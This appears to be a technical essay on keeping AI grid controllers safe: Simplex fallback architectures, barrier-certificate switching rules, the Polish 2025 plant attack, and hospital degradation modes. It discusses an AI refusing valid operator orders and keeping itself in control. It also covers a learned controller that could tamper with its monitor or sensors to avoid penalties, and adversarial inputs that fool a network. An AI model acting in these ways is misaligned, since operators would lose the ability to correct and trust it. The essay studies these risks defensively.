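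Zhang's controller estimates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the grid, such as passing clouds, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the controller's lack of knowledge about the situation. To separate them, the controller uses several predictions of the range of future costs that an action could lead to. If the predictions all give the same wide range, conditions are variable but familiar. If they give very different ranges, conditions are probably unfamiliar. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and calculates a cautious schedule from the equations of the network. (The choice of threshold is part of the switching condition, the rule that decides when control passes to a fallback.)

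Networks trained on similar data can agree and still be wrong. Zhang notes that ageing cables and transformers change the grid in small steps that often resemble noise, and that deliberately falsified inputs can remain very close to the training data. Handing control to the conventional optimiser does not help if the measurements are false, because it uses them too.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes an out-of-distribution detector with a guaranteed true positive rate. The detector learns how the environment normally changes from one moment to the next, then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide how large a prediction error is suspicious. It improved detection by up to 17% over earlier methods. Conformal guarantees generally hold only for cases similar to those used to calibrate the detector, so they may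 not hold during the worst grid emergencies.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing the likelihood of a change with the likelihood of its reverse would reveal unfamiliar conditions, and found no additional benefit. According to the paper, missed detections can permit hazardous operation, while false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the alarm.

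A designer can avoid relying on a detector by checking every proposed action, as in the hybrid controllers mentioned earlier. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a fixed program that quickly simulates each action's effect and blocks the action if it would be unsafe. The check works the same way regardless of how well the policy was trained. On a simulated grid, Malik found that ordinary learned policies were brittle under stress, while methods based only on safety rules were too cautious. The check still needs a correct model of the network, so a wrong line status like the one that made MISO's estimator fail could also lead the check to approve a dangerous action.

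### Cutting the data connection or the electrical connection

A controller that no longer trusts its messages can stop acting on them, disconnect its equipment from the grid, or do both. Each option suits a different situation.

| | Stay electrically connected | Disconnect electrically |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data connection | Normal operation, or doubt about a single source that others can replace | The grid is disturbed but messages are sound. A site built to run as an island separates and still receives forecasts and reconnection instructions |
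| Cut the data connection | Commands or remote data are in doubt, but local voltage and frequency are normal. The device runs on stored limits and local control | Messages are in doubt, and local measurements show danger or the site's protection may not work |

The controller should usually start by distrusting the communications network while staying electrically connected. Staff can easily reverse this step, and it avoids the kind of sudden generation losses that drove the Iberian blackout.

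Disconnecting on suspicion would also create another way to attack the system. Someone who could not forge a valid command might still send enough suspicious messages to make 200,000 batteries disconnect. The attacker would gain much less if the batteries instead moved gradually to their stored settings.

The loss of a permissive signal remains an exception. Cutting the data connection is also not enough if someone has altered the device's own software, because that software keeps running. An independent relay or a person on site then has to open the breaker.

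A plant can cut data in one direction only, rejecting incoming commands while still sending out measurements so that the grid operator can plan around it. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, can enforce this. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), advice on isolating vital systems, warns that a badly installed diode can harm operations by blocking the return messages that some connections need.

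### The attack on Polish energy plants, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, an intruder tried to destroy control equipment at wind farms, solar farms and heat plants across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cybersecurity response team, covers the wind and solar farms and a large heat plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, covers a smaller heat plant.

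| Target | What was lost | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Contact with the distribution operator, and remote control | Electricity generation |
| Heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers | No heat supply, because security software blocked the destructive program | Heat supply |
| Heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents | A steam turbine and water treatment, for a short time | Heat and electricity supply to customers |

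The wind and solar farms could generate power without the damaged equipment, much as Enercon's turbines kept running without their satellite link in 2022. This supports the case for staying connected, but generation continued partly because the intruder did less than they could have. CERT Polska concluded that the intruder had enough access to risk disrupting generation too. Its report cites analyses showing that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. A larger attack, or the same one on a smaller grid, might have caused instability.

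In two cases, the intruder also disabled a protection relay. A plant that keeps generating without a working relay may be unable to clear the next fault. Before a cut-off plant continues on stored settings, its controller should therefore confirm that the protection still works. If it can't confirm this and no other relay provides the same protection, it should disconnect the plant.

At the smaller heat plant, the disruption began at about 7:00. Contractors were doing maintenance, so staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew of similar events elsewhere. Staff at a single site often cannot tell sabotage from error, so failures without a confirmed cause are worth reporting even when the local explanation seems good enough.

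The plant's staff reset the affected controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. They began at about 7:30, but the intruder was active in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repairs. It would have been safer to cut outside connections first and save the logs if time allowed, although the staff had good reason to hurry because the plant heats homes and it was December.

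The intruder had reached the plant through a private mobile data network used for communication with the distribution operator. CERT Polska advises companies to treat such networks as untrusted. If a company cannot control or verify the network's security, it should trust the network no more than the public internet.

### Whether an AI may refuse an operator's command

Suppose a grid operator orders a battery plant to stop discharging, but the AI running the plant calculates that stopping would cause a shortage. The AI could treat the order as untrustworthy and refuse, even though it carries a valid signature.

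The argument for letting the AI controller refuse orders is that an impostor with a stolen key can pass every formal check. The controller can use local measurements to assess an order within milliseconds, faster than anyone on site could react. Genuine operators also issue wrong orders by mistake, and a controller that obeys every signed order would carry these out too.

The argument against this is that a controller with a false picture of the grid will also misjudge the orders meant to correct it. FirstEnergy's operators made this error in 2003 when they trusted their screens and discounted accurate phone calls. An AI working from the same frozen data could have rejected the same warnings faster and more consistently.

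False orders are also rare. Suppose a controller receives 10,000 genuine orders for every false one, recognises 95% of false orders and wrongly refuses 1% of genuine ones. It then refuses about 105 genuine orders for each false one it stops. Refusal is worthwhile only if a false order does more than about 105 times as much harm as the refusal of a genuine one. That could be true of an order to an entire fleet, but it is unlikely for a single battery. Wrongful refusals may also be most common in emergencies, because genuine emergency orders are rare and extreme and so look suspicious.

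A middle position is to give each device fixed limits that nobody can override remotely, and a physical override on site. If a device with a 5 kW limit is ordered to deliver 8 kW, it delivers 5 kW and reports the reduction. It doesn't need to judge who sent the order, and the operator can know in advance how it will respond. The AI can still warn the operator or ask for confirmation through another channel.

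The AI should not be able to refuse an order to hand over control to the device's stored settings. If it could, a faulty controller could keep itself in charge. An impostor who sends this order can only trigger behaviour that the designers have already made tolerable, including a gradual change so that a whole fleet does not switch at once.

Some fixed limits will be wrong and need to be changed. After the South Australian blackout of 2016, wind farm owners changed a harmful setting within weeks. If a similar setting in 200,000 home batteries could be changed only on site, the work would take 25,000 technician-days at eight homes a day. Requiring on-site changes is therefore better reserved for limits that prevent injury or damage to equipment. Companies could change other settings remotely, but only slowly, in batches and with a second person's approval.

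The physical override should work without the controller's software, for instance through a switch that opens the breaker directly. Someone who gains access to the switch could misuse it, but only at one site at a time. The main weakness is the time it takes staff to reach the switch, because substations like those attacked in Poland are usually unstaffed.

### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to compare the AI's outputs with other sensors. It also advises them to set safe operating bounds for their equipment and decide in advance when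 it will revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies think that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Human approval is too slow for the fastest responses. CISA and its partners acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggest adding points where a safety threshold or another sensor prompts human intervention. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to run the equipment manually. Reverting to manual control would then be a weak fallback.

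The guidance advises owners to ask suppliers for AI features that the operator can disable. This favours the operator in the dispute over refusal, although an impostor with the operator's credentials could disable them too. The guidance also recommends asking whether a product can work without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud. All of this is voluntary, and owners must choose their own thresholds.

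Separate advice covers running vital services with outside connections cut. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. The 2026 advice, issued jointly with CISA and other partners, gives an example of a gradual plan for a fictitious transmission company:

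1. Block remote workers from the control systems.
2. Block remote access from within the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut lower-priority connections to the control systems of other companies.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company should define in advance what triggers each step. A cloud-based AI scheduler would lose its connection by step 3, so the plant would need a local schedule or staff who can write one.

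Isolation can fail because of hidden dependencies, such as the shared storage, outside time signals and digital certificate services listed by the Australian Signals Directorate. A controller that cannot reach its certificate service may eventually be unable to verify genuine commands. Without an outside time signal, an ordinary clock could be minutes wrong after three months, which is far too inaccurate for differential relays. The agency recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may miss a dependency.

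During long isolation, software falls behind on security updates, and staff who carry data in on portable drives may bring malicious software with it. Isolation also does not remove software that an intruder has already installed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that CISA tells operators to plan for that possibility in the American version of the initiative. The initiative is not binding, but the firm expects it to be hard to ignore after an incident.

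The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that complete physical isolation may be impossible for organisations that depend on internet-facing services or widely scattered sites, and advises them to strengthen the boundaries of whatever must stay connected. An aggregator depends on both, because it reaches thousands of homes over the internet. If it has to cut that connection, only the controllers inside the batteries and chargers can still run the fleet.

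## The fallback controller and the rule for switching to it

A battery that loses its cloud scheduler runs on its built-in controller, part of which may itself be a neural network. In that case, the battery needs a simpler fallback controller with better-established behaviour, and a switching condition that determines which of the two is in control. The switch must happen while the fallback can still handle the problem, but switching earlier than necessary loses the better performance that was the reason for using a neural network.

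### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s when they wanted to try new control software on running machines, and they developed the Simplex architecture to solve it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller without safety guarantees that works alongside a simple safe controller, with a monitor that chooses between them. In a grid device, the learned controller would be the high-performance one and the fallback would be the safe one. The monitor is usually called the decision module.

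At each time step, the learned controller proposes a command. The decision module checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that command. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Engineers have to prove the behaviour of the fallback and the decision module, but not of the neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof. The paper also warns that they still need some confidence in the main controller, even with this protection. A neural network that triggers the fallback every few minutes may do no harm, but there is little point in installing it.

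A second copy of the same neural network would make a poor fallback. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants, the main concern about digital controls failing together is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use a different design. FirstEnergy had this problem in 2003, when its backup server took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components are especially prone to such shared faults. A droop controller uses no training data and shares little code with a neural network, so the same input is unlikely to make both fail.

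The principle has saved lives in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller in this case was the human pilot. The microgrid studies below offer weaker evidence because they all used simulators.

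### Recoverable states

A decision module that switches to the fallback controller only after the system crosses a safety limit switches too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can take over there and keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a small ground vehicle whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. From speed v and with maximum deceleration a, it needs a distance of

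d = v² / (2·a)

to stop. Its recoverable states are those in which every obstacle is further away than d. Better brakes would make more states recoverable, so recoverability depends on the fallback as much as on the situation.

Stored energy can limit how long a controller can safely wait before switching to the fallback, as braking distance does for a vehicle. Suppose a battery is supplying 400 kW to a hospital that is running as an island, and the fallback is to start a diesel generator. Allowing for one failed attempt, the generator may need 60 seconds to start, during which the battery must deliver 6.7 kWh. If only 5 kWh remains, the state is no longer recoverable, even though the lights are still on and the voltage and frequency are normal. A decision module that checks the battery once a minute should start the generator by the time the charge falls to 13.3 kWh, because the battery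 could lose another 6.7 kWh before the next check.

That calculation assumes the worst possible change during one step and adds it to the margin. Phan and colleagues list two less cautious methods: simulating the proposed command for one step, and calculating every state the system could reach within the step. Both let the learned controller go closer to the limit, but they need more computation and a good model.

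A stable fallback brings the system back to normal after a disturbance, but it must also keep the system within safe limits during the recovery. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, note that a robot can follow its path stably and still swing wide enough to hit something. Likewise, a frequency that dips to 47 Hz and then returns to 50 Hz is stable, but power stations may disconnect during the dip. A stability proof also usually covers only a limited range of conditions, so the decision module has to switch to the fallback before the learned controller takes the system outside that range.

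### Adjusting a command or checking a plan

Handing over control is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly too large. A command filter changes the command instead. It sends the permitted command u that is closest to the one the AI asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −σ(h)

Here h is the margin to a safety limit, and σ is a function that falls to zero as h does. Abdirash and Cui's limit in the previous section is one such rule, with σ(h) = β·h³. If an AI commands 500 kW from a battery that can safely deliver at most 430 kW, the filter sends a command for 430 kW.

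Filtering the AI's commands avoids a sudden change of control, but it leaves a faulty AI in control. The AI could hold the battery at its limit for hours with commands that the filter keeps trimming. A designer could combine filtering with switching by trimming small excesses and changing to the fallback controller if the filter intervenes for more than, say, a minute.

The usual Simplex design also requires a proof that the fallback works, which is hard to produce when the fallback is an optimiser or a second neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs.

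Suppose an AI proposes discharging a battery in an island at 500 kW for the next minute. The fallback controller produces a plan that starts with that command and then reduces the battery's output while a diesel generator takes over the load. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. A minute later, the AI proposes another command. If the plan built from it fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller does, provided that the decision module never accepts an unsafe plan and has a safe one to start with.

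Under one definition, a plan is safe if its last command can continue forever. A car can meet this condition by stopping at the roadside, but a generator eventually runs out of fuel. For an isolated grid, the designer would have to replace "forever" with a stated time, such as the time until a fuel delivery.

| Method | Response to an unsafe command | What engineers must prove beforehand | Main weakness |
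|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback controller takes over | That the fallback and the decision module work | Control changes abruptly |
| Command filter | The filter sends the nearest safe command | That a safe command always exists and the filter finds it in time | A faulty AI can stay in control, close to the limit |
| Black-box Simplex | The decision module follows the last plan that passed | That the decision module is correct and has a safe starting plan | Each step may need a lot of computation |

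A decision module could satisfy the safety proof by rejecting every new plan, which would make the AI useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the AI keeps control throughout if its commands are all recoverable and the fallback and decision module find a safe plan whenever one exists. Few real components meet that standard, so designers also need to measure how often their system switches to the fallback unnecessarily.

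### A switching rule from a barrier certificate

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, worked out a switching rule that is quick to calculate and tested it on a simulated microgrid. It relies on a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state x, where x lists quantities such as voltages and currents. The function is negative in every unsafe state. While the fallback is in control, it must also satisfy

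dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

which is the command filter's condition rearranged, so h cannot go from positive to negative. Every state in which h is positive is therefore recoverable.

Finding such a function is the hard part. Damare and colleagues began with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling as the system settles. This gave them a small region around normal operation that they could prove safe. They then used an optimisation program to enlarge the region step by step while keeping it inside the voltage limits.

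Once the controller is running, the decision module predicts what h will be after one more time step of length η if it accepts the proposed command u. The prediction is a Taylor series, which extrapolates from the present value of h and its rates of change:

ĥ = h + h′·η + h″·η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾·ηⁿ/n!

The module calculates the derivatives from the equations of the microgrid with u inserted, so a harsher command gives a lower prediction.

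A series with n terms is only approximate. Its error cannot exceed the largest value that the next term could take anywhere in the operating range:

λ = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| · ηⁿ⁺¹ / (n+1)!

Subtracting λ from the prediction gives the lowest value that h could really have. The bound holds only while every variable stays within its operating range, so the module also checks that none could leave the range during the step. If a voltage has an operating limit of 500 volts and can rise by at most 2 volts in one step, for example, the module stops trusting the bound at 498 volts. The complete rule is to switch to the fallback if

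ĥ − λ ≤ 0, or any variable is within one step's largest possible change of its operating limit.

Suppose the time step is 3.2 milliseconds and h is 0.10 but would fall by 20 per second under the learned controller's command. Using only the first rate of change, the module predicts that h will be 0.10 − 20 × 0.0032 = 0.036 after one step. If h″ never exceeds 2,000 per second squared, λ is about 0.01. The lowest possible value of h is then 0.026, which is positive, so the learned controller stays in control. If h is 0.036 one step later and the learned controller's next command would lower it at the same rate, the lowest possible value becomes −0.038, so the module rejects the command and switches to the fallback. Because h is still positive when the module switches, the fallback starts from a recoverable state.

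At every step, an earlier design that combined Simplex with barrier certificates calculated all the states the system could reach. The newer rule only requires evaluating a formula. In the microgrid tests, the barrier certificates were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, which a small processor can evaluate quickly.

### Returning control to the learned controller

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the original Simplex design stays in control permanently once it has taken over. This is simple and safe, but one brief misjudgement would put the learned controller out of use until someone reset it. Designers who want control to return automatically need a rule for switching back.

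If the learned controller got control back as soon as the switching condition was no longer true, control could pass back and forth every few milliseconds. The system would be just inside the boundary, where the learned controller's next command might trigger another switch. Jäger and colleagues warn that rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

Damare and colleagues therefore add a margin. Their rule returns control only if

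h ≥ m·η·|dh/dt|

and every variable is at least m steps' worth of change from its operating limits. The designer chooses m, which has to be greater than 1. In the example above, the module switches to the fallback when h falls to about 0.074. With m = 3 and h changing at the same speed, it returns control only when h reaches 0.19. Between these values, whichever controller is in charge stays in charge.

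The rule for switching back to the learned controller is a heuristic, but a poor choice of m does not make the system unsafe, because the decision module checks the learned controller's first command after the return like any other. A poor choice can still cause needless switching, which may wear out equipment such as breakers and valves.

Jäger and colleagues use a minimum waiting time, called the dwell time, that gives the fallback long enough to settle the system. Both approaches test the state of the system but not the controller about to regain control. If the neural network has a persistent fault, it will upset the system again after the fallback has settled it and the decision module has returned control. Phan and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which the module simulates the learned controller ahead of time and returns control only if the simulation shows no switch back to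 the fallback. While the fallback is in charge, their learned controller runs in shadow mode. Its commands don't affect the real system, but a training program uses them to correct the controller's mistakes.

### The microgrid experiment

Damare and colleagues tested their rule on a type of real-time power system simulator used in industry. The simulated microgrid had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The learned controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, regulated the solar inverter's voltage, and a droop controller was the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, which made the upper limit 0.4944 kV. The controllers acted every 3.2 milliseconds.

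To find out how early the rule switches, the researchers replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, and ran the test 100 times in grid-connected mode. On average, the decision module switched at 0.4921 kV, which is 2.3 volts below the limit. It switched after 127.4 steps, and the voltage would otherwise have crossed the limit after 130.2, so the margin was about 9 milliseconds. The learned controller can use most of the permitted range, but a delay of more than a few milliseconds in switching would use up the margin.

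They then compared the neural network with the droop controller in three configurations, starting both from the same 100 states.

| Configuration | Time to settle, neural network | Time to settle, droop | Average error after settling, neural network | Average error after settling, droop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar only, connected to the grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
| Solar and diesel, islanded | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
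| Solar, diesel and discharging battery, islanded | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The neural network settled about a third faster, was more accurate, and never triggered the fallback in these runs. But the practical gain is small. An error of half a volt is about 0.1% of the nominal voltage, and few customers would notice the voltage settling 35 milliseconds sooner. For this task, an engineer could reasonably use the droop controller all the time and do without a switching rule. The architecture is more useful where a learned controller does much better than the simple one, as it might in managing a battery's energy over a day.

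The tests with adversarial inputs are more informative about safety. An adversarial input differs only slightly from one that the neural network handles well, but it makes the network produce a dangerous command. The researchers used an algorithm that nudges the input in whichever direction makes the network's choice worse. From 100,000 starting states, it found eight such inputs for the first configuration, six for the second and five for the third. All 19 led to a violation of the voltage limit when the neural network ran alone, but none did when the decision module was added.

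A controller that acts every 3.2 milliseconds makes 27 million decisions a day, so even eight in 100,000 matters. Ordinary testing could easily miss weaknesses of this size, and someone looking for them could find them, which is a good reason to check each command as it comes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that no amount of testing and proof before deployment can guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

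After each of these switches, control returned to the neural network. With m = 2, the return took an average of seven steps in the first configuration, or about 22 milliseconds, and with m = 4 it took 16 steps. Meanwhile, a training program retrained the network. With m = 2, the retrained networks still failed on some of the adversarial inputs, but with m = 3 or 4 they handled all of them. The researchers retested the networks on the inputs used for retraining, so the result does not rule out new weaknesses on other inputs.

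### What the safety proof leaves out

The proof requires the decision module to receive the true state of the microgrid. It did in the adversarial tests, because each simulation actually started in the state that misled the neural network. However, falsified measurements would mislead the module too.

The proof also depends on the equations being right. Damare and colleagues derived the barrier certificate from a simplified model that ignored the behaviour of the connecting lines. Its voltages differed from those in the more detailed simulator by up to 0.4 volts in the first configuration and 1.4 volts in the third. The proof doesn't account for these small errors, and the margin in the switching test was only 2.3 volts. A real microgrid would probably differ from the model by more than the simulator did.

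Each configuration had its own barrier certificate. If the diesel generator trips, the certificate for three sources no longer describes the microgrid. The researchers disconnected the generator during some runs and the neural network held the voltage, but this is weak evidence that the old certificate would still have given a valid warning. A site with ten sources that can each be on or off has 1,024 configurations, so its engineers would need a certificate for each one or a single certificate conservative enough to cover them all.

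The 2022 experiments also kept the battery discharging throughout, because a battery follows different equations when charging and discharging. This is a serious restriction, since a battery's main purpose is to alternate between the two.

Later work removed some of these restrictions. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) extends the proof to systems that change between modes and to approximate models whose error has a known bound. Damare and colleagues tested the extension on a complex model of a real microgrid, and the switches again came only a few steps before a violation. Engineers still have to establish the error bound, and an unrecorded change in the network, like the wrong line status that disabled MISO's software in 2003, could push the model's error past it.

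The experiment defined safety as one voltage staying within limits for ten seconds. It did not cover frequency, the energy left in the battery or the fault current that relays need. A hospital's fallback has to meet limits on all of these for hours, and each additional limit shrinks the set of recoverable states.

### Learned controllers with guarantees of their own

Engineers can also train the neural network in a way that lets them prove properties of the network itself. In *Learning-Based, Safety and Stability-Certified Microgrid Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained controllers together with a function that serves as both a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a guarantee can and cannot provide.

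The neural network makes wind turbines support the grid's frequency after a sudden loss of power by briefly drawing on the energy of their spinning rotors. It learned to copy an optimiser that had calculated, for many different disturbances, the least support that would keep the frequency above a limit. The optimiser is too slow to use in the first seconds of a real event. A linear controller trained on the same examples could not copy the optimiser well.

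For stability, a Lyapunov function V has to fall at every time step:

V(x) = xᵀ·P·x, with V(next x) < V(x)

Here x lists the deviations of frequency, generator power and rotor speed from normal, and P is a matrix that the training program finds together with the network's weights. Activation functions, the curved functions that each artificial neuron applies to its input, make a neural network hard to analyse. Kamal and colleagues used the fact that the output of such a function always lies between two straight lines. If V falls for every output between those lines, it also falls for the actual network. The training program alternates between copying the optimiser more closely and restoring this condition.

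In a detailed simulation of a microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines, the frequency was supposed to stay at or above 59.5 Hz. After a sudden shortfall of 0.75 MW, it fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural network and to about 59.5 Hz with it. The controller used only measurements from its own turbine and the generator next to it, so it would keep working if the communication links failed.

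On the simplified model used for training, however, the frequency fell slightly below the limit in some runs. The proof shows that the frequency will settle on that model, but not how low it may go first. The optimiser minimises support, which puts the lowest frequency right at the limit, so a small copying error is enough to push it below. Kamal and colleagues note that such brief dips would not normally trigger load shedding and that a designer could train the network with a stricter limit. That would probably work in most cases, but it adds a safety margin without proving that the frequency will stay above the original limit, so a decision module with a fallback would still be useful.

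Abdirash and Cui prove both properties, for direct-current microgrids and without a neural network. Their Lyapunov function is based on the energy stored in each part of the circuit, which for one converter and its cable is

H = (C·v² + L·i²) / 2

where C and L are the capacitance and inductance, and v and i are the voltage and current. Connecting the parts moves energy between them but does not create any, so the sum of the local functions works for the whole microgrid, even though each converter acts on its own. Abdirash and Cui also suggest using such controllers to cross-check protection relays, since malware could change a relay's settings. The proof applies to an isolated microgrid in which every source connects to one shared bus, and larger networks with several routes between sources would need a new one.

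### Where the decision module should run

The decision module has to run on the device or site it protects. In the experiment by Damare and colleagues, the neural network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip to it took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control step, so every command arrived one step late. The safety check was on time because the decision module and the droop controller ran inside the simulator and compared each command with the current state. If the module had been in a data centre with a 40-millisecond round trip, it would have been more than 12 steps behind. With a margin of about three steps, the voltage would have crossed the limit some 30 milliseconds before the switch took effect.

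Slower decisions, such as when to start a diesel generator, could tolerate that delay but not a broken link, which is one of the main situations in which the device needs its fallback. The module should therefore treat a missing command like an unsafe one and switch to the fallback if the learned controller has sent nothing by the end of the step.

The decision module also has to be separate from the AI. If it shares a processor with a neural network, a program that freezes or fills the memory can make both fail. Mehmood and colleagues recommend putting the unverified controllers on their own hardware so that they cannot crash the module's operating system.

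Separation matters for training too. Damare and colleagues gave their neural network a large penalty whenever it triggered the switching rule, to teach it to propose safer commands. If the network could alter the rule or the readings the module receives, it could avoid the penalty without becoming any safer. The same applies to an AI scheduler that earns more money when the fallback interrupts it less often. Neither the AI nor any program that retrains it should be able to change the module's thresholds, model or sensors.

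A small module is easier to verify. The neural network that chose the voltage commands had nearly 200,000 adjustable parameters, while the rule that supervised it needed a polynomial with fewer than 100 terms and some stored bounds. An engineer can inspect and test these separately.

In a fleet, every device can have its own decision module. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a Distributed Simplex Architecture in which each unit runs a local safety mechanism, and the safety of the whole system follows from how these local guarantees interact. For batteries on one feeder, each module's limits would have to allow for what the neighbouring batteries might do in the same step. If 100 batteries share a feeder that can accept another 300 kW, at most 60 of them can safely add 5 kW each in the same step.

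## Specifying graceful degradation

The Simplex architecture gives a device two modes, one under the learned controller and one under the fallback. A hospital needs more than two modes, because it can lose its communication link, then the grid and then its generator, and each loss leaves it able to do less. Engineers call an orderly loss of function graceful degradation, but they can't check whether a site achieves it until they write down what the site must still do after each loss.

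A system degrades gracefully if it has an ordered set of modes, each with weaker guarantees than the one before, and meets the guarantees of whichever mode it is in. For each mode, its designers have to state the guarantees, the assumptions behind them, the conditions for entering and leaving, who or what has authority, and the longest permitted stay. Authority and duration are easy to forget. If two controllers have authority at the same time, they may send opposite commands, and without a time limit a site may spend months in a mode meant to last a few hours.

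### Weaker promises under weaker assumptions

Herlihy and Wing (1991) developed this idea for computer programs in *Specifying graceful degradation*. They arranged specifications in a "relaxation lattice", with each specification tied to a set of constraints. A program that can satisfy all the constraints meets its preferred specification. If a crash, a network failure or a security breach prevents it from satisfying some of them, a weaker specification applies, which also permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". For example, a program that normally takes the oldest item from a queue might take the oldest unlocked item instead.

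*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) defines one specification as weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and something more. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, it normally has to find it again within 5 seconds, but in murky water the limit becomes 15 seconds. The 15-second limit is weaker because any dive that meets the 5-second limit also meets it, while some slower dives meet only the 15-second one. Recovery means tightening the requirement again when the water clears.

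Unlike a list of modes, a lattice can branch to represent failures that have no natural order. A hospital's AI may become unreliable while the grid is healthy, or the grid may fail while the AI works well, and neither situation is simply a worse version of the other. The hospital example below still uses a list, and takes control away from the AI whenever the site separates from the grid. This loses some of the AI's help with rationing energy but leaves fewer cases to test.

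People often call a microgrid "resilient" without stating what it can withstand. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani, 2025) defines resilience as the largest disturbance a power system can take without breaking stated frequency rules. The paper bases its rules on the British grid code, including how fast the frequency may change, how low it may go and when it must recover, and calculates resilience for two small simulated systems. The result depends on the model, but another engineer can repeat the calculation and dispute it. A hospital could similarly claim to withstand a grid outage of 2 hours and 42 minutes without its generator, a figure worked out below.

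### A hospital with six modes

Suppose a hospital microgrid has 2 MW of load, of which 0.8 MW is critical. It has a 1 MW diesel generator and 3 MWh of usable storage, not counting a small amount kept for restarting. The AI dispatcher runs on a computer at the hospital, so it can keep working when the link to the utility fails.

| Mode | Promise | Assumptions | Enter when | Authority | Longest stay |
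|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI dispatch | All loads, at low cost, within the utility's current limits | Grid, link and AI are sound | Staff approve it | AI dispatcher | No limit |
| 2. AI dispatch within the last valid limits | All loads, within the last limits received | Grid and AI are sound | The link fails | AI dispatcher | 15 minutes |
| 3. Local rules while connected | All loads, within default limits | Grid and local measurements are sound | The limits expire or the AI fails a check | Site controller | Three days, then staff review |
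| 4. Island with all loads | All loads for a limited time | Protection works and storage is above its reserve | The grid fails | Site controller | 42 minutes on storage alone |
| 5. Island with critical loads only | Critical loads for at least two hours | Protection works and critical load stays within 0.8 MW | Storage falls to its reserve | Site controller | Until storage and fuel run out |
| 6. Shut down and ready to restart | No supply, but undamaged equipment | The switch and breakers can open | Storage runs out or protection fails | Duty engineer | Until staff restart the site |

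The controller leaves a mode when the entry condition of a lower mode becomes true. Moving back up needs separate conditions. The 15 minutes and three days are illustrative. The 15 minutes would come from the expiry time of the utility's last instruction, and the 42 minutes come from the energy in the battery.

### The night the diesel fails

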